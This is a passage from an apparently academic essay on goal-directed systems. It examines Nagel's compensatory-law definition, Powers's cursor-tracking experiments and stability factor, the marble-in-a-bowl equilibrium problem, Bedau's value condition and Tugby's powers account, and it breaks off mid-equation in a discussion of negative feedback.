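Nagel informally describes goal-directed systems as keeping G despite "a relatively extensive class of changes", but his formal definition requires only that K′(A) have at least two members. As Andrew explains, Braithwaite called the range of conditions under which a system reaches its goal its *variancy*, and counted the system as plastic if the variancy had more than one member. A device that could compensate for exactly two changes and no others would satisfy both definitions.

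Beyond this minimum, Nagel treats the question as a matter of degree. A system's *degree of directive organisation* with respect to changes in A is the size of K′(A). For changes in the environment, he calls the size of the corresponding class for F the *degree of plasticity*.

In the model, the degree depends on the length of the period T. If T allows one step after the disturbance, the system can offset four changes in A. With two steps it can offset six, and with three steps a maximum of seven. The degree also measures only changes in A. If somebody holds B at 5, this law leaves A at 3 and C at 4, and the sum stays at 12. A law that moved C to 2 would have restored the sum to 10. The model is therefore well organised against changes in A but badly organised against changes in B, and a single number for the whole system would not show this difference.

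Counting is easy here because A takes whole-number values. Nagel says only that the degree makes sense if we can specify a measure for the class, and for most real variables we have to choose one. The width of a blood vessel, for example, could be measured by its diameter or by the area of its cross-section. The equiprobability account had the same difficulty with time and speed, but it is less serious here because the choice of measure affects only the degree, not whether a body makes up for a particular widening of its vessels.

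We can sometimes compare how well two systems are organised without choosing a particular measure. If one system offsets every change that another does and more, it is better organised on any reasonable measure. We have to choose a measure when each can offset changes that the other can't. Suppose one person keeps her temperature in the range when the air is anywhere from 40 to 80 degrees, and another manages from 60 to 110. The second span of air temperatures is 10 degrees wider, but the first is more useful in a cold country. We could give more weight to the temperatures that occur more often, but the result would then depend on the climate as well as on the two people.

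Andrew's degree of goal-directedness, p, is the probability that the other variables change in the right way, whereas Nagel's degree is the range of changes for which they do. A regulator that responds to changes across a wide range, but fails one time in ten, has a p of 0.9. Another might never fail but cope only with very small changes. Nagel's definition is deterministic, so it does not allow for occasional failures unless we can trace them to some further variable. For real bodies and machines, it seems sensible to give both figures.

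### The choice of G and of the period

An investigator who uses Nagel's definition has to supply both G and T. T matters because adjustments take time. Over one second, a person's body offsets hardly any changes. Over an afternoon, it can offset many more by shivering and sweating. Over two hundred years, no human body keeps its temperature in any range, because no one lives that long. A claim that a system prefers a state should therefore include a period as well as a list of variables. Once the period is fixed, whether the system offsets a change within it is a matter of fact.

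G raises a harder problem. Rudner's count was meant to find the goal, but Nagel's definition can only be used to test a candidate for it. Some candidates fail, such as an internal temperature between 150 and 160 degrees, but too many pass. A temperature between 90 and 110 passes, because the body compensates for many of the changes that would take it out of that wider range. In the model, "the sum is even" also passes if we relax the one-to-one correspondence, as we had to for ranges. Moving A from 3 to 2, 4, 6 or 8 makes the sum odd, and in each case B and C then bring it back to 10, which is even.

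We can remove some of these by choosing the narrowest property that the system maintains. A sum of 10 is narrower than an even sum, and 97 to 99 degrees is narrower than 90 to 110. This does not help with properties that normally go together. While a person has a thermometer in her mouth, keeping her temperature in the range also keeps the mercury between two marks. But someone can separate the two by holding a match to the thermometer. The mercury goes up, and nothing in her body acts to bring it down.

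Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes a passage from *The Structure of Science* in which Nagel leaves open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis. The same system might count as either, "depending on the perspective from which it is viewed", and Nagel does not claim that every system has one correct goal. Part of his evidence is that people before Newton thought falling stones and rising smoke were heading for their natural places, and stopped treating them as goal-directed once they had a better physics. Nagel also thought that explanations by goals differ from ordinary causal explanations in emphasis, concentrating on what a process leads to rather than on the conditions that start it and keep it going.

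This seems to concede the sceptic's point that goals depend on human interest. Bedau thinks this view has implausible consequences. On this view, there would be no goal-directed systems if there were no people. There are also probably species that nobody will ever discover, and they would have no goals because nobody takes an interest in them. And people can care about a state of a system that isn't one of its goals.

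These objections are strong against the view that our interest makes a state into a goal, but weaker against the view that our interest only decides which states we ask about. An undiscovered animal would still compensate for changes in its temperature, and wanting a jar of water to stay warm doesn't make the water compensate. During a fever, someone whose temperature is climbing towards 102 degrees may shiver although she is already above 99. If we test the range from 97 to 99 at that moment, her body fails the test, because its adjustments are taking it further from that range. Her doctors might wish that her body were still maintaining the usual range, but that doesn't change the result.

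If Nagel's account is right, designers do not choose G either, since a system can have a goal that its designer never wanted. Tugby cites Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a weapon that turns out to be organised so as to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions.

Some later philosophers of biology have tried to base the choice on the system itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) reports that explicitly cybernetic accounts have fallen out of favour, while related "organisational" accounts, which explain what the parts of an organism are for, have revived. On an organisational account, the heart has the function of pumping blood because circulation keeps the whole organism alive, including the heart. If we extended this idea to preferred states, G would have to be a state that helps the system continue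 to exist. Body temperature would qualify, but "the sum is even" probably would not. Thermostats would no longer have preferred states, because a room at 20 degrees does nothing to keep its thermostat in existence.

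## A person holding a cursor steady and the test by disturbance

An observer can use Nagel's definition to test a proposed goal, but not to find one. Suppose a woman is moving a handle up and down while a cursor on her screen stays almost level with a row of dots. To find out whether she is holding it there, an onlooker who has not heard her instructions can push the cursor and watch whether her hand moves to push it back. William Powers's *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) turned this idea into six experiments and a method for discovering what a system prefers.

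### A disturbance that the subject cannot see

In each experiment, a practised subject moved a stick that pivoted near the elbow. Sixty times a second, a computer set the cursor's height by adding two numbers:

c = h + d

Here c is the cursor's position, h is the handle's position and d is the disturbance, all in the same units. One routine generated d from random numbers, and another routine smoothed it so that it hardly varied faster than one cycle in five seconds. The subject could detect d only through its effect on the cursor, and she could not learn it because no two runs used the same pattern. Powers had begun with regular waves, but a critic suggested that subjects were memorising them.

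Each run began with the disturbance, d, at zero, so that Powers could record where the subject put the cursor. The disturbance then varied for about a minute. In the first experiment, he asked subjects to keep the cursor level with the centre row of dots. The cursor typically strayed by about 2 per cent of full scale, while the handle traced a mirror image of the disturbance.

Powers summarised such runs with correlation coefficients, which are 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relationship and 1 or −1 when they have a perfect one. The table gives typical coefficients without their signs. The last row comes from later experiments with several cursors.

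| Quantities compared | Size of the correlation |
|---|---|
| Disturbance and handle | above 0.99 |
| Controlled cursor and either of these | below 0.1 |
| Handle and an uncontrolled cursor, or that cursor's disturbance | 0 to 0.8 |

This looks paradoxical. The subject can learn about the disturbance only from the cursor, yet her hand follows the disturbance almost perfectly and barely correlates with the cursor.

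The explanation seems to be that the cursor's error determines how fast the handle moves, not where it is, as Powers's data suggested. Suppose the handle moves down at k units per second for every unit the cursor is too high. To cancel a disturbance that is rising at 5 units per second, the handle has to fall at about the same rate, so the cursor must be about 5/k units too high. The remaining error depends on how fast the disturbance is changing, not on how large it is. Over a long run, the disturbance is rising about as often as it is falling at any given height, so the error has almost no correlation with the disturbance.

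Powers thought this undermined the basis of experimental psychology, because a standard analysis would discard the cursor as irrelevant. According to an article in the magazine The Psychologist, Powers's theory predicts no "reliable statistical relationship between input and output". That seems too strong, because comparing the cursor's error with the handle's *speed* should reveal a relationship, unless hand tremor obscured it. But the warning is fair for anyone who compares only positions.

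In the fourth experiment, Powers changed the connection between handle and cursor so that the handle had up to three times as much effect, for its displacement, near the ends of its range as in the middle. The subjects' hand movements changed by just the amounts needed to compensate. The cursor still strayed by only about 2 per cent, and most subjects noticed nothing different. The near-perfect correlation between disturbance and handle can therefore mislead, because it looks like a fixed law of how the person responds. The subjects preferred a position of the cursor, not any particular movements of the hand.

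### The reference value

In the second experiment, Powers asked subjects to hold the cursor in "some other position" of their choice, and they did so just as accurately. The *reference value* is the value at which a system keeps a variable when nothing disturbs it. In a 1973 article reprinted in *Living Control Systems*, Powers defined it as the value at which the system makes no effort to correct the variable. A reference value is therefore one kind of preferred state.

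Perceptual control theory, which grew out of this work, holds that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to reference values that come from inside them. A driver sets the reference value of a cruise control by pressing a button. But *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* points out that an experimenter can only ask a person to adopt a reference value, and the person may refuse.

Powers also believed that the nervous system contains a reference signal and compares its perceptions to it, and he wrote that another name for this signal is "purpose". *PCT and Beyond* (2016) similarly describes reference variables as "internal preferred states". The tracking data show that the subject keeps the cursor at one position and opposes whatever would move it, but they do not establish that such a signal exists, because a mechanism without a separate signal could produce the same behaviour.

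### The test, step by step

In the fifth experiment, the screen showed four cursors, each with its own disturbance. The handle moved cursors 1 and 3 in one direction and cursors 2 and 4 in the other. The subject chose one cursor and held it steady. To find out which, an experimenter can use what Powers called the test for the controlled quantity:

1. Guess the variable, for example the height of cursor 1.
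2. Disturb it by a known amount that the system could plausibly counteract.
3. Predict how much the variable would change if nothing opposed the disturbance.
4. Compare this prediction with the change that actually occurs.
5. If the actual change is much smaller, check that the system's own action accounts for the difference.
6. Check that the system can sense the variable.

If the guess fails, the experimenter tries another. For the sixth step, Powers covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, and the cursor began to wander. Covering the other cursors made no difference.

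The test can be done without a computer. Powers imagined a soldier standing at attention with his arms straight down. A sideways force of one kilogram should raise a limp arm about 30 degrees, but the soldier's arm moves only one degree. The prediction already allows for the arm's weight, so his muscles must account for the 29-degree difference.

The fifth step matters because things can resist disturbance without controlling anything. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) gives the example of a nail, which holds an object in place against the forces on it. The paper therefore counts something as a control system only if it uses a source of energy to maintain the variable.

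### The stability factor

For the tracking experiments, Powers replaced the single push with a statistical comparison. The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation. V_obs is the variance of the cursor's observed position, and V_exp is the variance we should expect if the handle and the disturbance moved independently of each other, which is the sum of their separate variances. The stability factor is

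S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs)

Suppose the cursor can travel 100 millimetres. The disturbance by itself would move it with a standard deviation of 14 millimetres, and so would the handle, but together they move it with a standard deviation of only 2. Then V_exp = 14² + 14² = 392 and V_obs = 2² = 4, so

S = 1 − √(392/4) = 1 − 9.9 = −8.9

The cursor varies about a tenth as much as it would if the hand moved independently of the disturbance. A value of 0 means that the subject is not controlling the cursor, and a positive value means that her movements make it less stable. In experiments like the first three, Powers typically found values from −4 to −9 for the controlled cursor. Uncontrolled cursors scored between −1 and +1 in short runs and close to 0 in runs of ten minutes.

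The figure of +1 is puzzling because S cannot exceed 1 − √½, or about 0.29. This limit follows from the fact that the variance of a sum of two quantities is at most twice the sum of their variances. Powers may have been giving a rough range or using a slightly different calculation.

He also treated S as a number of standard deviations, and concluded that the chance that no control system was present was between one in thousands and one in billions. But S is a ratio of two spreads and doesn't account for the number of independent readings in a run. With such a slow disturbance, a minute provides only about two dozen independent readings. A correlation of −0.99 over that many readings is still overwhelming evidence of control, but we can't calculate the odds from S alone.

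### How the test joins the two accounts

The stability factor measures both a departure from a baseline, as the equiprobability account requires, and compensation, as the compensatory-law account does. The position of the cursor is the sum of h and d, and so

V_obs = V_h + V_d + 2 Cov(h, d)

The first two terms add up to V_exp. The last term contains the covariance, which is negative when the handle tends to go down as the disturbance goes up. If the covariance is zero, V_obs equals V_exp and S is 0. In the worked example, the covariance is (4 − 392)/2 = −194, a correlation of −0.99. The cursor's variance can fall below the baseline only if the hand offsets the disturbance, so here a drop below the baseline is the same thing as compensation. In Nagel's terms, the disturbance supplies the primary variations and the hand supplies the adaptive ones.

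A subject who leaves the handle alone scores 0, because V_h is zero and the cursor varies exactly as much as the disturbance. A subject who waves the handle at random also scores 0 over a long run.

This test avoids the grouping problem because nobody has to divide the screen into states and count them. Measuring in inches instead of millimetres doesn't change S. The experimenter can also get a baseline without disabling anything in the subject, by using the computer's rule, c = h + d, to calculate how the cursor would have varied without control. Outside the laboratory, an investigator has to work out how the system's actions and the disturbances combine, and a mistake will give a false baseline.

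### Where the test can mislead

The table shows how a skilled subject can get a poor score for cursor 1. The figures are invented, the variances are in square millimetres, and the last two rows ignore tremor.

| What the subject does | V_d | V_h | V_obs | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds cursor 1 still | 196 | 196 | 4 | −8.9 |
| Does the same against a weak disturbance | 1 | 5 | 4 | −0.2 |
| Moves cursor 1 in a pattern as large as the disturbance | 196 | 392 | 196 | −0.7 |
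| Keeps cursors 1 and 4 level | 196 | 98 | 98 | −0.7 |

The last three scores all fall within the range that Powers found for uncontrolled cursors in short runs.

In the second row, the subject is as steady as in the first, but the disturbance is smaller than the unsteadiness of her own hand, so she has almost nothing to offset. S therefore depends on both the subject and the disturbance, and two subjects' scores are comparable only if they faced similar disturbances. A very strong or fast disturbance is also a problem because it can overwhelm a system that normally controls the variable well. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) makes the general point that how much an experiment reveals about a behaving system depends on the structure and diversity of the disturbances.

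The third row shows what happens when the preferred value changes. In his third experiment, Powers asked subjects to keep the cursor moving in a slow rhythm. They did so despite the disturbance, but S counts the intended movement as a failure of control. One solution is to compare cursors. The psychologist Richard Marken wrote a program in which a person steers one of several numbers around a screen, and the program identifies it by picking the number whose movements correlate most weakly with the mouse's. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* reports that this works whatever pattern the person chooses. The margin can be narrow, though, since with a pattern as large as the disturbance we should expect correlations of about 0.71 for the controlled number and 0.82 for the others.

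How long the experimenter watches also matters, as it did for Nagel. Suppose somebody orders Powers's soldier to point at a passing helicopter. His arm resists a brief push, but over several seconds it moves steadily upward and sideways because he keeps changing his preferred arm position to keep pointing at the helicopter. The experimenter can confirm this by asking the pilot to change course. An experimenter who saw only the slow movement might conclude that the soldier had no preferred arm position.

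In the last row, the subject prefers a relationship between two cursors. Powers's sixth experiment asked subjects to hold constant something other than the position of a single cursor. They could keep cursors 1 and 4 level, because the handle moves them in opposite directions, or keep three cursors in a straight line. He counted 16 variables that a subject could control, including the positions of the four single cursors. When cursors 1 and 4 stay level, each follows the average of their two disturbances, which varies less than either disturbance. An experimenter who tested only cursor 1 over a long run might therefore think the subject was controlling it weakly. Testing the difference in height would give a much lower S. Powers advised revising the definition of the variable until the observed change is as small as possible compared with the predicted one, but this finds only the best definition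 that somebody has thought of.

Sometimes keeping one variable constant also keeps another constant. A fielder running to catch a ball might be keeping its image rising at a particular speed, or might only be preventing the speed from changing. A constant speed has a rate of change of zero, so a fielder who controls the speed also appears to control its rate of change. To distinguish the two, the experimenter needs a disturbance such as one that changes the speed and then stops. A fielder who controls the speed will restore the original one, while a fielder who controls only its rate of change will leave the new speed as it is. *Ensoul* (2023) reports that the test results support control of speed. It also notes that the test identifies what a system is controlling during a particular task, not everything it could control. In Powers's sixth experiment, for instance, a subject with one handle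 could control only one of the 16 possibilities at a time.

### Later uses and an early criticism

Later researchers have built models of this kind for cursor tracking, catching fly balls and nurses' choice of work schedules, according to *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* (2020). It reports that the models can reliably tell individuals apart, at least in simple movement tasks, but leaves open how to apply them to changes during psychological therapy. In a related proposal, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) suggests measuring how many features of a signal an animal can control independently and how well it can maintain each one against disturbance.

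In a 1973 letter that Powers later reprinted, the psychologist William Baum objected that much of this was not new. He pointed out that behaviourists already accepted that behaviour and its consequences form a feedback system. B. F. Skinner had also defined a unit of behaviour by its effect on the environment, so that different movements with the same effect count as the same behaviour.

But an action has many effects, and we cannot tell from Skinner's definition which of them the animal is maintaining. When a rat presses a lever for food, it also closes an electrical circuit. Powers argued that if somebody left the circuit open and worked the food dispenser another way, the rat would do nothing to restore the current. The rat has no preference about the current, even though every press produces it.

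## A marble in a bowl and the problem of counting too much

A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom, but nobody thinks the marble is trying to get there. The bottom is a *stable equilibrium*, meaning the forces on the marble balance there and push it back if it moves slightly away. Bedau calls the difficulty of excluding such systems the "equilibrium problem", and it affects both accounts of preference.

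Suppose the bowl is 20 centimetres across, someone bumps the table now and then, and the marble spends 95 per cent of the day within a centimetre of the centre. Seen from above, that circle covers 1 per cent of the bowl, so the marble is there far more often than it would be if equal areas were equally probable. Taking the baseline from a disabled mechanism doesn't exclude the marble either, because on a flat tray it would stay wherever the last bump left it. On the compensatory-law account, the push is a disturbance and the slope supplies a force that offsets it. The marble also shows plasticity, because it returns from any side, and persistence, because it returns after any push too weak to send it over the rim.

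Watching the marble more closely doesn't help either. Near the bottom of a round bowl of radius R, a marble that slides without friction at a distance x from the centre has an acceleration of

a = −(g/R)x

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and the minus sign means that the marble speeds up towards the centre. An engineer could build a cart with a sensor and a motor that drives it towards a mark on the floor with an acceleration of −Kx. If K equals g/R, the cart and the marble move in exactly the same way, and with equal friction they come to rest in the same way too. Someone who thinks that the cart prefers its mark but the marble prefers nothing has to find the difference in how they work, because there is none in how they move.

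We can respond by accepting that the marble is goal-directed, adding a condition that it fails to meet, or giving up on defining goal-directedness by behaviour and mechanism alone.

### Accepting the marble

Tugby, in *Teleology*, suggests that the marble may be goal-directed to a lesser degree than a homing missile. The marble rolls back to the bottom from anywhere in the bowl, but if somebody puts it on the floor, it stays there. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have been comfortable with simple examples, since in 1950 they counted a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed.

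Nagel rejected this broad use of "goal-directed" because he thought the term would then apply to "well nigh all processes" and no longer distinguish anything. A cup of tea cooling to room temperature would have a goal, and so would water running downhill. This objection is not decisive, because a property that everything has to some degree can still be useful. Everything has a temperature, for example, but saying that an oven is hot is still informative.

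But Nagel's own measure of degree, the range of changes that a system offsets, doesn't rank systems sensibly. Ignoring friction and rolling, a marble set moving from the bottom of a bowl of depth h stays in the bowl if its starting speed is less than √(2gh), which is about 1 metre per second for a depth of 5 centimetres and 2 metres per second for 20 centimetres. The deeper bowl doubles the range, and a mineshaft would increase it much further, but the marble would be no more like a missile in either. A defender could count the *kinds* of change instead. The marble offsets only changes in its own position, whereas a missile can cope with wind, a moving target and a bad launch. This gives a better order, but it requires a decision about what counts as a kind.

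Bedau adds that if we count every equilibrium system as goal-directed, we will assign the wrong goal to a faulty goal-directed system. A thermostat with a bent contact might keep a room at 26 degrees when the dial is set to 20, and we would have to say that its preferred state is 26. But any account based on what a system actually does has this consequence, including one that excludes the marble. It is an objection only for someone who already thinks a goal is what a system *ought* to reach.

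### Nagel's condition of independence

Nagel's own solution relied on a requirement he took from Sommerhoff, that the variables in his definition can vary independently of each other.

A pendulum shows how this is supposed to work. If a bob of mass m hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its path with a force of

F = mg sin θ

Gravity pulls a 100-gram pendulum bob back with 0.17 newtons at 10 degrees and 0.34 newtons at 20 degrees. The angle fixes the force, so nobody can arrange for the bob to be at 10 degrees while gravity pulls it back with 0.34 newtons. In the thermostat room, by contrast, somebody can switch the heater on by hand when the air is already at 30 degrees. The heater will then run in a hot room until the thermostat's contact opens again, which will happen soon.

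Bedau points out that it is unclear which variables have to be independent. He compares pendulums with the system that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90 per cent water, in which the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. One pendulum hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Another hangs from a balloon, so that gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises. A third has a steel bob and a magnet underneath. He thinks it obvious that none of these additions gives a pendulum a goal.

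| Requirement | What it excludes | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| At least two independent variables | The marble and the simple pendulum | The rubber-band and balloon pendulums pass |
| At least two independent restoring forces | Those two pendulums as well | The magnetic pendulum passes |
| Restoring forces that are also coordinated | The magnetic pendulum as well | The kidneys and muscles fail, since each responds only to the blood |
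| No simple, direct link between deflecting and restoring forces | The marble and the simple pendulum | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum passes |

For the last row, Bedau imagines linked pendulums in a chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal connections are long and indirect, but he sees no reason to think the system has a goal.

These examples damage Nagel's separate requirements more than his definition as a whole. In Nagel's definition, the other variables have to change in response to the disturbance, in a way that offsets it. The bob's swing to one side does not make the balloon rise or change the traffic on the bridge. The pull of gravity along the bob's path does respond to the bob's position, but at any given length and altitude the angle fixes that pull. So we should require the disturbed variable and the compensating variable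 to be independent. Bedau agrees that this would exclude all three modified pendulums, but he thinks it would exclude too much.

### The objection from working organisms

When a healthy mammal's blood contains too much water, its kidneys remove more. As long as the system works, the size of the disturbance determines the size of the correction, much as the angle of a pendulum determines the force on it. Andrew Woodfield argued along these lines in 1976 that the condition excludes the systems it was meant to describe.

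Nagel returned to the problem in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977), the first of two lectures published together as "Teleology Revisited". As Bedau reports his reply, the variables have to be independent *apart from* the balance that the system itself brings about. Nagel's example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. If somebody disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The laws of nature alone do not link the two, so the link must come from how the machine is put together.

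This makes the condition depend on what we count as a law of nature. Nagel said that if the relation between the governor and the engine's speed were itself a law of nature, the engine would no longer count as goal-directed. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, he required only that no *known* law connect the variables, and he accepted this relativity as an honest admission about the state of science. A discovery in physics could therefore stop a system from counting as goal-directed without changing anything in the system.

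Bedau replies that the marble passes this version too. If somebody shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, displacing the marble no longer produces a restoring force. So the balance between displacement and restoring force depends on the system's structure, as it does in the steam engine. Cutting a pendulum's string destroys the balance in the same way.

This seems right as an objection to what Nagel wrote, but the marble differs from the governor and the kidneys in a way that can be shown without dismantling anything. With the governor still connected, a mechanic can hold its arms in while the engine races, so that the valve stays open and the speed is not corrected. A doctor can give a patient a diuretic, and her kidneys will keep removing water although her blood is short of it. Nobody can do the equivalent to the marble. A finger can hold it halfway up the side, but the slope still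 pushes it against the finger, and will do so unless someone changes the bowl or moves the marble.

We could therefore require that the compensating variable respond to the disturbance through a link that someone could interrupt without changing the disturbed variable's value or damaging the rest of the system. This requirement excludes the marble and all the pendulums, and includes the thermostat, the governor and the kidneys. It also depends on what someone could do to the system, not on which laws we know.

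An island of foxes and rabbits meets the new requirement. The two populations can occur in any combination of numbers, at least for a while. If there are suddenly more rabbits, the foxes breed faster and eat the surplus, and in simple models where the rabbits' food is limited, both populations settle back to their earlier levels. A farmer could interrupt the link between them by fencing the foxes out. Yet few people would say that the island prefers 40 foxes and 900 rabbits. Some philosophers would not mind counting it as goal-directed. Tugby thinks the water cycle might well be a goal-directed system, and on that view an island might be one too.

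### Feedback and work

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had suggested a more familiar condition in 1943, that a goal-directed system has *negative feedback*. Some of its output returns as input and limits later output. The heater warms the air, and the warmer air switches the heater off. Tugby pairs this with Nagel's condition because it is hard to think of a feedback system whose controlling variables are not independent.

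But we can also describe the marble as a loop. Its position determines the force on it, the force changes its position, and the new position determines a new force. To explain why this is not feedback, we have to add that a thermostat has one part that registers the temperature and a separate part that changes it. So the feedback condition seems to exclude the marble only because it already requires something like an interruptible link between parts.

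Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* distinguishes goal-directed systems from stable ones by effort, much like the energy requirement that stopped a nail from counting as a control system. A stable system returns to equilibrium without doing any work, whereas a goal-directed system has to intervene actively to reach a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. This requirement is related to the idea that a goal-directed system must be far from equilibrium. Gravity does work on the marble as it rolls down, but this only returns the energy supplied by the push, about a thousandth of a joule for a 5-gram marble raised 2 centimetres. A heater that makes up for an open window uses a separate source of energy.

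This also misclassifies some systems. A table-tennis ball floating in the upward jet of a hairdryer returns to the middle when nudged, and it stays up only while the hairdryer uses electricity. But it works much like the marble, because its position in the jet determines the force on it. In many greenhouses, a cylinder of wax opens the roof vent by expanding as it warms. All the energy that opens the vent comes from the heat the vent is there to remove. If the energy has to come from somewhere other than the disturbance, the greenhouse has no preferred temperature, even though it regulates its temperature much as a room with a thermostat does. Requiring an interruptible link gives better results here, because a gardener can hold the vent shut on a hot day.

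### Whether a preferred state must be good for something

Bedau concludes that the search for a better mechanical condition is a mistake. He thinks the marble lacks value, not complexity, because its return to the bottom doesn't benefit anyone or anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine.

To test this diagnosis, Bedau leaves the marble as it is and adds a beneficiary. In one example, a creature has an organ of balance that consists of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and the creature stays upright as long as the object stays at the bottom. In another, a person puts a bowl with a marble in it on a table to find out whether the table is steady. The marble rolls exactly as before, but it now has a function and is part of a goal-directed system. Bedau considers the reply that the larger system makes the difference,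 not the benefit. He answers that a marble-like system could also be part of a complex solar system, and neither would have a goal.

The comparison with the solar system shows that size and complexity are not enough, but the creature, unlike a solar system, uses the marble to compensate for being pushed over. As Tugby points out, an object can have a function without having a goal. A coat peg, for example, has a function because people use it in pursuing their goals. The organ could get its function in the same way, by helping the creature regulate its balance. We would then need to say what makes the *creature* goal-directed, and the example doesn't show that the answer has to mention value.

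Natural selection and design offer another explanation of why goals so often benefit somebody. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, natural selection has eliminated living systems that were not organised for survival. Engineers mostly build regulators that somebody wants. Together, selection and design would produce the pattern Bedau describes even if value were not part of what a goal is. The evolutionary half of this explanation does not by itself settle whether value is part of what a goal is. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, calls natural selection a mechanistic process that accounts for end-directed structures, yet Bedau lists him as holding a position on value roughly like Bedau's.

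A thermostat in an abandoned house is a harder case for the value view. It keeps the empty rooms at 20 degrees, and nobody is better off. Bedau allows for such cases by adding that somebody need only have *believed* or *intended* the behaviour to be of value. But suppose the dial slipped to 20 by accident after the last owner left. Nobody wanted the empty house to be at 20 degrees, yet the thermostat still offsets draughts to keep it there. We can say that it was built to regulate *some* temperature, but this doesn't explain why the preferred temperature is 20. We have to look at what the thermostat does to find that out.

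This is consistent with Bedau's account, because he offers value only as a necessary condition for goal-directedness. Rain, for example, is good for a plant, but the plant does nothing to bring it about. Anyone who accepts the value condition still needs something like compensation to tell which of the many good states a system is directed to.

Bedau's account also depends on what "good for" means. On his account, water is good for a plant because it promotes the plant's own interests, which do not depend on what anyone else wants. The water flowing into a draining bath keeps the whirlpool going but isn't good for it, because a whirlpool has no interests. This account needs a theory of which things have interests, and Bedau does not offer one. If a plant's interests are facts about its health that a botanist can discover, as he thinks is plausible, then value may be one more descriptive condition.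 If people project value onto the world, as some philosophers believe, then the sceptic was right, because people project goals too.

Those who think that goals are descriptive can agree that benefit explains why we care about some preferred states, or why a system with those states exists, but they deny that benefit makes a state preferred. Their view seems better for predicting what a system will do after a disturbance, since a thermostat responds to a draught in the same way whether or not anyone benefits from the temperature. The value condition better explains why we call some systems faulty, since a thermostat stuck at 26 degrees is faulty only by a standard that doesn't come from its own behaviour.

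### Goal-directedness as a power

Tugby gives up a different part of Nagel's project, the assumption that we can explain goal-directedness without using any notion of being directed. He keeps plasticity and persistence and leaves value aside. He compares goal-directedness to a *power*, such as the solubility of sugar. Sugar in a dry cupboard is soluble even if it never dissolves. On a realist view of powers, solubility is a real property of the sugar, and it explains why the sugar would dissolve in water.

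Goal-directedness would then be a power of a complex system to bring about some outcome from various starting points and despite disturbances. A thermostat that nobody ever turns on can have such a power, so it can be goal-directed without having regulated anything. Tugby draws on Nick Kroll, who treats every power as a state directed at an end. When something activates the power, either the end comes about at once or a process begins that would lead to it if nothing interrupted.

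The marble fits this description very well, because releasing it at the rim starts a process that would end with the marble at the bottom if nothing interrupted it. Almost anything else that physics describes would fit it too. Tugby therefore distinguishes powers that are merely directed at an end, such as those of an electron's charge, from goal-directed powers, which belong to complex systems and are both plastic and persistent. The difference again lies in how the system is organised, and he suggests looking for mechanisms such as negative feedback. Tugby acknowledges that if the threshold for plasticity and persistence is low, most or even all powers might count as goal-directed.

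So powers are meant to explain what makes it true that a system *would* compensate, but they do not solve the equilibrium problem. Someone could accept them and still disagree with Tugby about the marble. A follower of Nagel would object that the theory puts directedness into electrons to explain it in thermostats, when the aim was to do without it. Tugby admits that it isn't clear how a system could have a power to reach an impossible goal. A person can spend years trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses, which mathematicians proved impossible in 1882. Her work may be both plastic and persistent, but no power could produce the outcome she is trying to reach.

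## A missile, an empty mousehole and goals outside the system

A thermostat's preferred state is a temperature of the room it regulates, and we can describe it without mentioning anything outside the room. To state a homing missile's goal, we have to mention its target. Suppose two identical missiles come down at the same point on the map with the same speed and heading. One hits a ship. The other hits the sea, because its ship is a kilometre away and a floating flare has drawn it off course. Their heat sensors might even give the same readings. A description of the missiles alone would be the same in both cases until impact, but only the first missile has reached its target.

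It seems more natural to leave the ship in the environment and allow a preferred state to be a relation to something there. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described appetitive behaviour, such as an animal's search for food, as feedback round a loop that lies partly in the organism and partly in its surroundings. He found that the same description fits self-steering torpedoes. We could instead keep the earlier definitions by counting the ship as part of the system. Nagel's G would then be the property that the distance between missile and ship is zero. But the captain will steer away from the missile, so one part of this system would work against the other, and whether a hit is the pair's preferred state would depend on which of them is faster.

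### A correlation with another object

The best-known definition of this kind grew out of a wartime project. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict an enemy aircraft's position from its track, so that gunners could aim where the plane would be when the shell arrived. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between one state and another.

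Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study machines and animals by comparing an object's inputs with its outputs and ignoring how the object is made. They define behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. They call it active if the object supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes directly from the input, as when somebody throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event, as a torpedo does when it makes contact with a ship.

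A machine can serve a purpose without being purposeful by this definition. A clock's movement doesn't tend towards any final condition, and somebody can just as well fire a gun at random. A torpedo that seeks its target, however, is purposeful in itself.

Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under the control of negative feedback, in which the remaining error determines what the object does next. Feedback doesn't guarantee success, however. Suppose a machine points 10 degrees to the right of a lamp, and at each step it turns back by k times the error. Then

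new error = (1 − k) × old error

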